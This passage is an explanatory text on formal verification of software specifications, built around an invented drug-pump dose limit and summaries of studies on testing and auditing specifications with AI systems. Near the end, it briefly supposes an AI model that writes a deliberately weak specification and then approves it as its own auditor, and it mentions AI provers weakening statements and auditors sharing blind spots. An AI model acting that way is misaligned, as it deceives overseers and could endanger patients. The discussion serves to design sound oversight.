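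One of Dickson's examples is a machine that must never make a harmful virus. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

Dickson also cites the landing software of the Perseverance rover as an example of what verification achieves today. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software for internal errors, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

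A buyer also has to know whether the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden modification, so Dickson expects any guarantee about a physical system to require intensive and continuous inspection.

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, replies that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can describe a range of behaviour that is wider than what really happens. Then

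real behaviour ⊆ modelled behaviour, and all modelled behaviour is safe ⇒ all real behaviour is safe

For example, a model may state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. For viruses, Ammann would ask whether any protein in the virus could get it into a human cell, a much smaller question than what the virus does to the whole body. This test would reject some useful gene therapies, because a cautious model rules out some things that are safe.

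Ammann limits the claim to well-understood fields, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and does not think it applies to chatbots. Ammann also counts on monitoring and a backup system, like those described earlier for self-driving cars.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the critic who objected to verifying the weights of AI models, likes such monitoring but says it would be pointless if anybody really had a guarantee. That is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", but combining a proof with monitoring still makes sense, because the proof establishes A ⇒ S and the monitor checks whether A still holds. The harder problem for Ammann is that nobody can prove that real behaviour stays within the modelled range. That is a claim about the world, so engineers have to support it with measurements.

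### The objection and the replies applied to the pump

The dose limit of 10 mg in any 60 minutes is a good test because it concerns a physical quantity. The original world model assumes that each motor step releases exactly 0.1 mg, but no real motor is that precise. Suppose measurements show between 0.09 and 0.11 mg per step. With 100 steps in an hour, the pump could deliver 11 mg and break the limit. (All figures in this example are invented.)

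A cautious model assumes 0.11 mg for every step. The controller must then stop at 90 steps, because

90 × 0.11 = 9.9 mg

Nobody has to model the friction in the syringe or the flow of the liquid. The drawback is that some patients who need the full 10 mg will get as little as 90 × 0.09 = 8.1 mg. Ammann's reply succeeds on this point.

But the model also assumes that the drug leaves the pump in no other way. If the syringe is loose and hangs above the patient, gravity can draw the drug out while the motor stands still. A more cautious figure for each motor step does not help, because there are no steps to count. The engineers could add a flow sensor that closes a clamp and stops the motor when the flow in the preceding 60 minutes exceeds what the motor can explain by 0.5 mg. If gravity can draw out at most 6 mg a minute and the clamp closes within 10 seconds, another 1 mg escapes. Leaving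 room for this extra 1.5 mg reduces the permitted number of steps to 77:

77 × 0.11 + 0.5 + 1 = 9.97 mg

The limit now holds even if the syringe is loose, as long as the sensor and the clamp work. Monitoring replaces an assumption about gravity with assumptions about two parts that engineers can test before each use. It also makes the pump less useful, because a patient can now get no more than 77 × 0.09, or about 7 mg, in an hour.

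Human error can defeat both measures. Suppose a nurse loads a syringe with a drug five times as strong as the controller is programmed for. Each step may now release 0.55 mg, and 77 steps may release about 42 mg. The flow sensor raises no alarm because it measures the volume of liquid, which is normal. The hospital needs another protection, such as a barcode on the syringe that the pump reads.

Dickson's objection therefore describes work that a proof of the dose limit leaves undone, but it is no reason to give up on the proof. Every pump needs inspection, because the measurements on one motor may not apply to another. The objection is much stronger against a theorem that the pump never harms the patient. Tolerance for strong painkillers differs greatly between people and changes with age, illness and other drugs. A limit low enough to be safe for everyone would leave many patients in pain,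 and no sensor in the pump can determine what counts as harm for a particular person.

### What an auditor should demand

An auditor should ask for a written list of assumptions to go with the proof. Each one needs an owner, meaning a person or organisation that has to answer for it, and a way to detect that it has failed. For the pump, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Owner | How somebody would notice a failure |
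|---|---|---|
| The compiler translates the controller correctly | Software supplier | Tests compare the compiled program with the model on many random histories |
| The log survives a power cut | Software supplier | Testers cut the power at random moments, and the pump checks its log at every start |
| A motor step releases at most 0.11 mg | Pump manufacturer | Technicians weigh the output of every pump at the factory and at each service |
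| The sensor and clamp stop a leak in time | Pump manufacturer | The pump tests both before each use |
| The clock is accurate | Hospital engineers | The pump compares its clock with the hospital network every day |
| The syringe holds the expected drug at the expected strength | Hospital pharmacy | The pump reads the barcode, and the pharmacy tests samples |
| The program on the pump is the one in the theorem | Hospital engineers | A computer compares the two files at every start |

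Naming an owner for each assumption matters because assumptions often fail where one team's work meets another's. Chapar's developers relied on a network property that their own shim layer did not provide. A named owner has to confirm the assumption before the product reaches a user.

The list also shows where further effort would do the most good. If the assumptions fail in a given year with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, the probability that at least one fails is at most

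p₁ + … + pₖ

whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose that six of the pump's assumptions each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and the one about the syringe has a 1 in 50 chance. The total is at most 2.06%, and the syringe accounts for 2 percentage points of it. The hospital would gain almost nothing from another proof checker and a great deal from a better barcode system.

Buyers also need the list to compare products. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for a cryptographic technique called zero-knowledge proofs, points out that two verified results can rest on very different assumptions. Two suppliers could both advertise a verified pump even though one's theorem is about the source code and the other's is about the compiled program.

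A list can leave out assumptions nobody has thought of, so an auditor should ask for tests of the whole product, including its verified parts, as in the lean-zip experiment. Every crash then points either to a missing requirement or to an assumption that belongs on the list. The list also needs a date. Computer Things warns that the surroundings of verified code can change long after the proof, for instance when a supplier alters a service the code uses. If the hospital buys syringes from a new manufacturer, the theorem about the pump stays the same, but somebody has to measure the motor steps again.

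There will be no practical way to detect when some assumptions are false. For these, the auditor should ask what would happen if the assumption were false, and whether the hospital can leave enough margin to keep the patient safe.

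## How can a specification be tested before anyone relies on it?

Tests of the finished pump can reveal a false assumption about the motor or the syringe. People can also test the theorem statement itself, often before anyone has written a proof. Tests cannot prove the statement correct, but a single case where the formula does not match the intention shows that the formula is wrong, and computers can produce such cases quickly.

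### Testing the pump theorem

The cheapest test is to show that the assumptions can all hold together. For the pump, this means proving that at least one run exists:

∃ r: r ∈ Runs(C)

This would have exposed the two contradictory conditions on the log, which left Runs(C) empty. But a run in which nobody ever presses the button is enough to pass, so it is better to ask for a run in which the pump works as hard as the theorem allows:

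∃ r ∈ Runs(C), ∃ t ≥ 0: D(r, t + 60) − D(r, t) = 10

If each motor step releases exactly 0.1 mg, a patient who keeps pressing the button soon produces such a run, with 100 steps in an hour. A controller that never runs its motor fails this stricter test. The original controller also fails it if somebody has defined D in millilitres of a solution containing 5 mg per millilitre, because its hourly total then never exceeds 2 millilitres.

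A correct statement should also imply smaller facts that nobody disputes. If the pump delivers at most 10 mg in any 60 minutes, it delivers at most 10 mg in any 30 minutes, because the total never falls:

D(r, t + 30) − D(r, t) ≤ D(r, t + 60) − D(r, t) ≤ 10

The clock-hour version of the limit does not imply the 30-minute limit, since it permits 20 mg between 9:45 and 10:15. The tester has to derive the 30-minute limit from the statement alone, because the original controller respects it whichever statement the hospital chose.

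People can also try the formula on histories that they already know to be acceptable or dangerous. A history with 20 mg delivered at 9:20 would not distinguish the two versions of the limit, because both rule it out. To distinguish them, the overdose has to be delivered partly before and partly after the start of a new hour.

In mutation testing, the tester deliberately introduces a small error into the controller and checks whether the theorem still holds. If it does, the statement does not cover whatever changed. To show that the theorem fails, the tester needs a run of the altered controller that violates the statement. A broken proof is not enough, since the old proof may break only because it mentions a line that is no longer there. The table applies this test to the correct limit, the clock-hour limit, and the requirement 100 − s ≥ 0, which is always true in Lean.

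| Altered controller | Any 60 minutes | Clock hours | 100 − s ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows 101 steps instead of 100 | Fails | Fails | Still holds |
| Looks back 59 minutes instead of 60 | Fails | Fails | Still holds |
| Resets its count every hour | Fails | Still holds | Still holds |
| Never runs the motor | Still holds | Still holds | Still holds |

Automatic tools mostly make small changes like those in the first two rows. These changes immediately expose the empty requirement, but the clock-hour limit passes both tests and still permits twice the intended dose. Finding that fault requires a search for a dangerous controller that satisfies the statement, which people can now delegate to an AI system. The search would also find the controller that never runs its motor.

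### IronSpec and its successors

Programmers used mutation this way before AI systems wrote proofs. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes a programmer who verified a smart contract, then made 32 faulty versions and ran the prover on each to check that it rejected them all. The programmer distrusted both the long specification and the prover, and this test could reveal a fault in either.

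*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a more systematic set of tests and illustrates the problem with a function that sorts a list of numbers. A beginner might require only that each number in the output be no greater than the next, but a function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing as many times as it does in the input.

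IronSpec has an automatic checker that flags a function if its specification does not tie the output to the input, as in this example. Developers can also write small proofs that the specification permits or forbids a particular result. The third method changes the specification but not the program. If the program still satisfies a stricter specification, it does something the original specification did not require, and a developer has to decide whether the omission was intended. For the pump, this could expose the clock-hour mistake, because the original controller also satisfies the stricter limit, which covers any 60-minute period.

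Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification bugs in six open-source verified systems, at least one in each. They chose to alter specifications because they are shorter than programs and a computer can discard alterations that only weaken a specification. *MutDafny* (2025) returns to altering programs, specifically those written in the verification language Dafny. It reports that IronSpec's altered specifications revealed two faults in 14 methods, which suggests that IronSpec's other tests found most of the ten bugs.

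Random testing also works surprisingly well. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that such testing flagged missing requirements in around 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks.

### Tests based on a user's examples

A specification can be tested even if there is no program yet. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a method that needs only inputs with their correct outputs. Write S(i, o) for the claim that output o is acceptable for input i. For each example, the tester checks that

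S(i, o) is true, and S(i, o′) is false for an altered output o′

If the first part fails, the specification rejects a right answer. If the second fails, the specification may accept a wrong answer, or the input may simply have several right answers.

Lahiri applied this to an AI-written specification for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required that the result contain no repeats and that, for every x,

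x ∈ result ⇒ x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b

The specification accepts an empty list for any inputs, as do the Python assertions described earlier for the same task. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔ fixes this, because every shared element must then appear in the list. The whole evaluation found three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

Lahiri says that only the user can supply the correct outputs. The TiCoder system tries to ask the user as few questions as possible by generating several candidate programs and looking for inputs on which they disagree. For the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], it might ask whether the answer should be [2, 2]. If the user says no, that rules out every program that keeps repeats.

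In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the improvement was far larger than with the teaching method for temporal logic. TiCoder's users had to judge one concrete answer at a time, which is easier than judging a formula. For the pump, a useful question would be whether 10 mg at 9:59 and another 10 mg at 10:01 is acceptable, since one version of the limit allows it and the other forbids it.

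### Checks on formalised mathematics

*Beyond LLM Judge*, the study of formalised formulas that found the contradictory assumptions about the Fresnel integrals, combines two mechanical tests with AI judges. The numerical test evaluates a statement at sample points. The vacuity test replaces the conclusion of a proved theorem with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The vacuity test exposed the Fresnel error after every AI judge had accepted the statement.

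The numerical test found an error of another kind. A problem in a graduate-level collection claimed that for any suitable function f there is one constant C that limits the size of a certain expression by C|z|ᵐ⁺¹, for every m and every complex number z with |z| ≤ 1. For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the claim becomes

|z| ≤ C|z|²

so C would have to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches 0. The Lean version was a faithful translation of a false claim. AI judges that compared the two texts found no difference and approved it.

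The table compares the combined method with a single AI judge, GPT-5.5. A statement counts as accepted if the method raised no objection to it.

| Collection | Wrong statements among those accepted: combined method | GPT-5.5 alone | Objections to statements labelled correct: combined method | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate problems | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
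| Undergraduate problems | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combined method misses fewer errors but flags many more statements labelled correct. Some of those flags were right. When experts reviewed the graduate problems, they found 61 real defects in statements labelled correct, compared with 35 false alarms. The result for special functions deserves more caution, because the researchers built that collection themselves and based some of its deliberate errors on past mistakes.

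A statement that covers too few cases can pass both mechanical tests, because it is true in every case anyone checks. The clock-hour limit is an error of this kind.

### SWE-Proof: 500 real bugs

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, tested specifications on a much larger scale, using 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each bug had a known fix and hidden tests that the fix passes. An automated pipeline of AI agents wrote a specification of the corrected behaviour, a program that provably meets it, and usually a version with the original bug, which had to fail the specification. The agents used axioms to describe the functions that a fix leaves unchanged, rather than formalising whole projects, and tested those axioms by running the real functions. They did this separately for three verification tools, Nagini, Velvet and Lean.

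Ma and colleagues then asked the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 to fix the bugs, giving it different amounts of help.

| What Claude had besides the report and the code | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and the pipeline's specification, which also reveals the location | 94.0% to 96.2% |

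A good specification helped a lot, but one that Claude wrote itself did not. Passing the hidden tests was also weak evidence that a fix was correct. Without help, Claude passed them on 85.0% of the bugs, but only 58.2% of its fixes also passed a check in which an AI auditor searched for an input that Claude's fix handled wrongly and the known fix handled correctly.

Supplying a specification did not help with larger tasks. Claude solved 61.2% of 242 such tasks unaided and between 55.8% and 59.9% with the pipeline's specification. Ma and colleagues suggest that the specification led Claude to focus on only part of the required change.

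In a separate experiment, Claude had to write only a specification and a program that met it. Between 46.0% and 61.4% of the specifications passed an audit by three AI judges, depending on the verification tool. The most common fault was leaving out part of what the bug report required, which affected 42.5% of specifications on average. The specifications rarely accepted a buggy version of a function they covered.

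### The search for wrong programs

The pipeline's own specifications went through tougher tests. All 1,709 versions with the original bugs failed to meet them, as they should. Of 25,457 programs with small deliberate errors, 211 still met their specifications. Not all of these cases mean the specification is faulty, because the change may affect only something the specification rightly leaves open.

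AI auditors then attacked each specification without seeing the known fix. They tried to write a program that met the specification but that a reader of the bug report would call wrong. The verifier, not the auditor, decided whether an attack had succeeded. Ma and colleagues report on 3,002 specifications, about a quarter of them in structured English, which no verifier can check. The auditors found no successful attack on 2,997, broke two, and reached no conclusion on two more, which leaves one unaccounted for. The released collection excludes the two broken specifications and the two inconclusive ones.

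The count is low because the pipeline sent a specification back for revision whenever an attack succeeded. Suppose 300 of 3,000 specifications are faulty and the auditors can recognise half of these faults (both figures are invented). After revision, the auditors would find no faults, but 150 faulty specifications would remain.

One of the bugs shows how the attacks worked. Django, a framework for building websites, normally clears a record's identifier from memory after deleting the record from the database, but one fast route skipped this step. The fix is a single line. An early specification let through two wrong programs that relied on extra information from the database, which in practice would have required another query. The pipeline rewrote the specification so that programs could not read that information. The auditor then wrote 20 more candidates. The verifier rejected 18, the software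 could not translate one, and one met the specification.

The successful candidate was correct. It cleared the identifier before the deletion and restored it if the deletion failed, and it passed all 41 hidden tests. Without those tests, the audit would have counted a correct program as evidence of a faulty specification. Another control added a false assertion to the correct program. The verifier had to reject this version, because accepting it would mean that the assumptions were contradictory and that every program would pass.

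To calibrate the audit as a whole, Ma and colleagues needed specifications in which faults were common, so they used 2,000 that Claude had written for itself while fixing bugs. A stronger model audited these without seeing Claude's fixes or the test results, and rejected 63.6%. Its three votes on each specification usually agreed. Fixes failed the hidden tests 22.3% of the time when their specification had failed the audit, and 2.1% of the time when it had passed.

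So the auditors can find faults, and the low count does not come from a habit of approving everything. But the calibration supports some of their judgements better than others. Nearly all of the predictive power came from specifications that left out required behaviour or ruled out correct behaviour. The outcome had no statistically significant link to whether a specification let buggy programs through on the functions it covered, which is closest to what the search for wrong programs tests. All the judges were also language models, so they may overlook the same things.

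Specifications that pass the audit can differ in what they require. For the Django bug, the Nagini and Velvet specifications both passed. The Nagini one requires the program to restore the identifier if the deletion fails, and allows only one deletion request. The Velvet one requires only that the identifier end up cleared and that the reported number of deletions be right, so a program could meet it and still mishandle a deletion that the database refuses.

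### Requirements that nobody thought of

Donaldson recalls the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. The same is true of specifications. Testing a specification is also limited because each test compares the formula with something people already know, such as a history they consider dangerous or a fix they accept. Tests therefore cannot check the formula against a requirement nobody has thought of.

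A bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows how a specification can accept a wrong program when a requirement is missing from the written record. The bug report described a function that could return a threshold above 1 where only probabilities made sense, and included a suggestion to cap the value at 1. The maintainers instead made that threshold infinite, and the hidden tests require this. A specification based on the report would accept the capped version, which the maintainers reject. Ma and colleagues' pipeline could avoid the mistake only because it had access to the fix and the tests.

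Some requirements also concern things outside the formal model. In a set of 266 larger tasks, Ma and colleagues found 22 for which none of the three tools could produce a useful specification. Most of the 22 tasks only renamed or moved code, which didn't change the values the program computed, and the specifications could describe only those values.

Tests can still help people discover a missing requirement by accident, for instance if a search for unusual runs turns up the 10 mg delivered in one minute and a clinician objects. The computer cannot flag that run as a fault, because the run satisfies every written requirement. If the patient is also receiving a sedative from a second pump, no search will find a dangerous combination of the two drugs, because the model describes only one pump and one drug.

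## Who should write, audit and approve the specification?

A nurse who has looked after patients with two pumps might think of the sedative at once, so the faults that remain in a specification depend on who writes, audits and approves it. AI systems can already do much of the writing and auditing, and in some tests they find faults that careful experts missed.

### Three ways to divide the work

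In the simplest arrangement, people write the statement and an AI system proves it. Comparator enforces this division, so the AI system cannot weaken the statement to make its task easier. If they make the dose limit too strict, the proof usually fails or the pump is useless, and somebody looks for the reason. But if they write clock hours by mistake, the AI system proves the weaker theorem without anyone noticing the error.

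An AI system can also draft the statement for people to approve. This suits a hospital where nobody can write Lean, because people read formulas more reliably than they write them. But they easily approve a wrong draft that looks right. In an experiment described earlier, programmers approved about half of the incorrect conditions.

A third arrangement adds a different AI system to audit the draft before people see it. It can read every definition, try special cases and attempt a disproof.

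| Division | Faults it tends to catch | Faults it tends to let through |
|---|---|---|
| People write, AI proves | Statements too strict to prove; attempts by the AI system to weaken the statement | Weak statements that their authors believe are correct |
| AI drafts, people approve | Differences from the requirement that a reader notices | Plausible mistakes, especially in definitions far from the formula |
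| AI drafts, a different AI audits, people approve | Many of those mistakes as well, including odd special cases | Faults that both AI systems overlook; requirements missing from the text they compare |

A hospital could also ask an engineer and an AI system to formalise the same requirement separately, because each might expose some of the other's mistakes. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), people and AI models often failed on different programming problems. The study's validity check passed 50 human-written specifications and 59 from a group of AI models. Together these covered 80 problems, but only 29 had a valid specification from both.

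Suppose the engineer limits the dose in any 60-minute period (condition E) and the AI system limits it in each clock hour (condition M). A prover can establish E ⇒ M, because every clock hour is a 60-minute period. It cannot prove M ⇒ E, so somebody has to ask a clinician which limit is right. If both had chosen clock hours, the prover would confirm that the two conditions agree, and the comparison would not reveal the mistake.

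### AI audits of expert work

The best evidence for AI auditors is the *Annals of Mathematics* project described earlier. AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements that Browning and colleagues had written and reviewed, and missing assumptions in 7 of the papers.

The team audited each file with Claude Fable 5, then OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude again. It told the models to look for subtle errors in the statement and in every definition behind it. The models could test special cases, or look for an easy proof or disproof, because an easy proof of a hard theorem suggests that the formal statement is wrong. People reviewed the findings before anyone changed the released version.

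The human review had already found slips in two other papers. One paper had "least" where its author meant "greatest", and the other left out a technical condition on two sets. Because the human review came first, the experiment shows how much an AI audit adds to it, but not how much a human review would add to an AI audit. The published results also don't include the number of false alarms.

By October, AI provers had produced accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. Those 40 are therefore not false, but a statement that is too weak could also have been proved.

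An AI auditor that gives only an overall verdict can pass over a missing condition. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FYAN*, describe a system called Fyan that has to account for each part of the requirement:

1. An AI model divides the informal text into objects, assumptions and claims, with quotations, before it sees any Lean. A separate call to the model reviews the result.
2. Ordinary code divides the Lean statement into the same kinds of parts.
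3. The AI model matches the parts and describes how each matched pair differs.
4. Code grades each part from 0 to 3 and gives the whole statement the lowest of these grades.

If the text assumes x > 0 and x < 1 but the Lean version assumes only x > 0, the code records an omission because nothing matches x < 1. By default, a statement passes only with a grade of 2 or 3.

Zhao and colleagues compared Fyan with a direct judge, the same AI model asked for a single verdict. They used 300 formal statements, half of which experts had labelled as inconsistent with the text. They then rechecked all the labels under a stricter rule, which allows a difference only if a reader can see at a glance that it is harmless. Of the 150 statements that experts had accepted, 56 failed this recheck.

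| Labels | Auditor | Inconsistent statements missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' original labels | Direct judge | 27 of 150 | 8 |
| Experts' original labels | Fyan | 19 of 150 | 39 |
| Stricter labels | Direct judge | 75 of 206 | 0 |
| Stricter labels | Fyan | 46 of 206 | 10 |

The stricter labels favour Fyan, because its designers chose the rule and built it into the system. Of the 56 relabelled statements, 36 are equivalent to the text, but showing this takes an argument. Another 12 rely on something the text doesn't state, and only 8 are not equivalent to it.

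Some of those differences are still serious. One exercise concerns two ways of rearranging a set that never move the same element. The Lean version, which experts had accepted, assumes that exactly one of the two moves each element. It also assumes that doing one rearrangement after the other puts everything back. These two assumptions contradict each other, so the theorem is vacuous.

All 46 of Fyan's misses under the stricter labels happened because the AI model recorded a real difference as a harmless change of notation. The code could only grade what the model had recorded.

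Zhao and colleagues accept more false alarms because they consider a missed error much worse. A false alarm leads to another round of drafting, but a missed error enters the library and later proofs rely on it. A missed error is also much worse than a false alarm for a pump, provided that people keep taking the alarms seriously, since an engineer who has dismissed 39 false alarms may dismiss a real one too.

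AI models also differ in the kind of error they tend to make. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked two models whether results from three mathematics papers had a complete and faithful Lean version. Of Gemini 3.8 Flash's positive answers, 17.9% were wrong. None of GPT-6 Sol's were, but it recognised only 52.4% of the results that qualified. Only 7 results qualified, so the percentages are rough. GPT-6 Sol's errors would be preferable in a safety audit, but people would have to deal with many unnecessary objections. Venturim and colleagues advise that a person confirm a favourable verdict before anyone relies on it.

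### How people confirm statements on Prove2Me

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where people and their AI agents formalise mathematics together. A project can contain thousands of theorems, far too many for people to audit, so they audit only a small core. Each project, called a mission, has a human captain, who doesn't need to know Lean.

1. The captain's agent drafts the main theorem, its definitions and the most important intermediate results.
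2. A separate agent receives the Lean code without the source text and translates each statement back into ordinary mathematical language.
3. The captain compares the translations with the source and has to click on each statement to confirm it.
4. The website compiles the confirmed statements and publishes them in a form that nobody can edit.
5. A moderator reviews the mission before it opens.

Agents can then add as many other lemmas as they like, and nobody has to audit those lemmas. In one mission, an agent built its argument on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing condition, and the corrected lemma went into the finished proof.

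The website can record that the captain clicked on a statement, but not how carefully the captain read it. The captain also proposed the mission, so the moderator's review is the only required check by another person.

An outside audit shows that a "Proved" label can still overstate what has been proved. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) examined ten missions on faster ways to multiply large whole numbers. Prove2Me marked five of them as proved, but only three establish the full claim in their source. The other two prove it only for particular fixed numbers. Similarly, a supplier might prove a pump's dose limit for one syringe size and advertise the whole pump as verified.

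Three unfinished missions have the opposite fault. Their sources depend on five unproved assumptions that the formal targets omit, so even a complete formalisation of the sources would not prove the targets. A single auditor made these judgements, relying on Prove2Me's own checks of the proofs.

Mickus and Petkevičius recommend showing two ratings for each theorem, one for how complete its proof is and one for how much of the original claim it establishes. On their scale from 0 to 4, a finished proof of a special case gets a 3 for the proof but at most a 2 for the claim.

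### What translation back can hide

Translating the Lean back into ordinary language lets people who can't read Lean take part in the audit, and a literal translation can be clearer than the formula. In an example from Chen and colleagues, about products of whole numbers, the translation shows that the two sets in the statement need not be related and that n = 0 is included, both of which are easy to miss in the code.

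However, the person approves the translation, while the kernel checks the formula. A translator can silently correct a mistake by writing what the author must have meant. The expression 12^(1/7) appeared in Lean code during the work that Mickus and Petkevičius examined. Lean treated 1/7 as whole-number division, which gives 0, so the expression meant 12⁰ = 1. A translator could easily call it "the seventh root of 12". Similarly, a translator could translate the always-true requirement 100 − s ≥ 0 as "the motor makes at most 100 steps".

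Ordinary language may also be too vague to reveal a difference. If the hospital's document limits the dose "in an hour" and the translator writes "in each hour" for the clock-hour formula, the two texts appear to match. A translator who doesn't see the definition of D cannot report that D is in millilitres. Contradictory assumptions can also go unnoticed in the translation, as they did with the formula about the Fresnel integrals.

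Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, tested back-translation on 3,234 pairs, each matching a requirement with a formal statement in one of four languages. One AI model translated the statement into English without seeing the requirement, and another compared the translation with the requirement. The benchmark score averages the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. Back-translation scored 4 to 6 points higher than a single model given both originals and the same list of hints.

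For Lean, however, the whole gain came from accepting more faithful statements. The share of unfaithful statements that the method caught fell from 95.9% to 88.4%. A hospital that worries most about missed faults should therefore not replace direct comparison with back-translation.

The translator also has to work without access to the requirement. When Amster and colleagues gave it the requirement, the share of unfaithful statements that the method caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, probably because the translations echoed the requirement.

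*Beyond the Library* (2026) combines the two methods. Its system runs two audits by translation back and two by direct comparison, using different models within each pair. It first removes AI-written comments from the Lean code, because a comment such as "limits the dose in any 60 minutes" could persuade an auditor that the formula sets that limit even if it doesn't.

### Auditors with the same blind spots

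AI auditors can share blind spots, just as proof checkers and human reviewers can. Suppose that each of two auditors misses a faulty statement with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The probability that both miss it is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If each auditor misses a faulty statement with probability p = 0.2 (an invented figure) and the misses are independent, 4% of faulty statements get past both auditors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of two models that judged the same claims. If the auditors' misses were equally correlated, 8% would get past both.

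An auditor from another developer should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or architecture. But accurate models also made more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that similarity rises with capability. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges from different companies and with different designs still tended to make the same mistakes. These studies tested other tasks, such as answering multiple-choice questions and grading against a rubric, so the results may differ for formal specifications.

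Better auditors can still be worth having, even if their errors become more alike. If p falls to 0.05 while ρ rises to 0.5 (also invented figures), both auditors miss about 2.6% of the faults, compared with 8% before. But adding the second auditor now only about halves the missed faults, from 5% to 2.6%, whereas before it cut them from 20% to 8%.

This calculation concerns honest mistakes. A model that writes the specification, the proof and the audit might also pursue the same aim in all three, such as getting the pump approved. It could deliberately write a weak limit and then pass it as the auditor, and for such faults ρ would be close to 1. None of the cases described earlier is evidence of this, but it takes little effort to guard against it by choosing an auditor from another developer and preventing the two systems from exchanging messages.

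A different kind of check may help more than another opinion. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a false statement in a benchmark for AI provers. Several leading models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, had compared the statement with its source and found no error. An AI system then exposed the error by trying and failing to prove the statement in Lean, and experts confirmed it.

Wang and colleagues use AI reviewers only to decide what to look at first, because those reviewers may have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the statements. A human expert checked every theorem the system had to prove against its textbook source and found nothing to correct. The statements may all have been faithful, or the expert may have missed some faults, and the project kept no record of the individual checks. A hospital could estimate how reliable such an audit is by hiding a few known faults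 among the statements and counting how many its auditors find.

### The case for AI auditors and the case for human approval

One argument for relying on AI auditors is that people do this work badly, as the mistakes in the *Annals* statements show. An AI auditor can reread every definition whenever one changes, which few people would have the patience to do. AI auditors are also getting better. In the tests by Amster and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91 and 95 when it compared the two originals directly, and translating back added almost nothing to its score. But many of the faults in those tests were crude, such as a statement replaced by its opposite.

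If this progress continues, people may soon add very little by comparing a formula with a clear written requirement. But the comparison can't reveal what the requirement leaves out. In one Fyan test, the Lean version of a textbook exercise added the assumption that a space has finitely many dimensions. The experts accepted the addition because the textbook assumes this throughout, while Fyan rejected it because the exercise doesn't mention it. Fyan applied its rule correctly, but only someone who knew the book could say what the exercise meant.

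The pump's engineers need such outside knowledge too. According to an ACM Queue article on safety-critical software, engineers can list a system's hazards only after they understand what it is supposed to do. Over time, AI may weaken this argument for human approval. An AI system with access to incident reports from thousands of hospitals could identify dangers that no single nurse has seen, so a hospital should consult both its nurses and the AI system.

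Knowing the hazards does not settle how much risk is acceptable. A lower dose limit prevents some overdoses but leaves more patients in pain. The hospital has to choose between these harms and be able to explain the choice to patients and their families. An AI auditor cannot lose a medical licence or pay compensation, so a person or an organisation has to answer for the decision.

If a doctor signs a Lean formula without understanding it, the signature gives the hospital someone to blame but doesn't make anyone safer. The doctor should approve what a doctor can judge, such as the limit itself, the patients it is meant for and a set of example histories. A Lean specialist should confirm that the formula handles those histories as the doctor wants. AI auditors can help both of them without making the final decision.

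### Certification of aviation software

Aviation has dealt with a similar division for years. Software on civil aircraft normally has to meet the DO-178C standard. According to NASA, the standard's formal-methods supplement, DO-333, gives guidance to developers who want to use formal methods as part of certification.

In 2010, Brown, Delseny and colleagues, members of the group that drafted the supplement, explained their proposals in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*. Under these proposals, developers who translate a requirement into formal language must show by review or analysis that the result is a "conservative representation" of the original. This is the condition T ⇒ N that the hospital's theorem has to meet. Brown and colleagues warn that it becomes hard to show when the gap between the informal and formal versions is large.

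They also point out that a proof covers a requirement completely but cannot show that no other requirement is missing. Developers therefore have to show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output. If they can't, they have to measure which parts of the program their tests have exercised, because code that no test reaches may indicate a missing requirement. Some testing of the finished program is required either way.

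This completeness check would miss the second pump, because that pump's sedative is not an input to the first. According to an analysis for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, DO-178C relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the requirements for the whole system. Specialists study hazards to the aircraft before the software team starts. A hospital needs a similar study of everything at the bedside, whatever it proves about the first pump.

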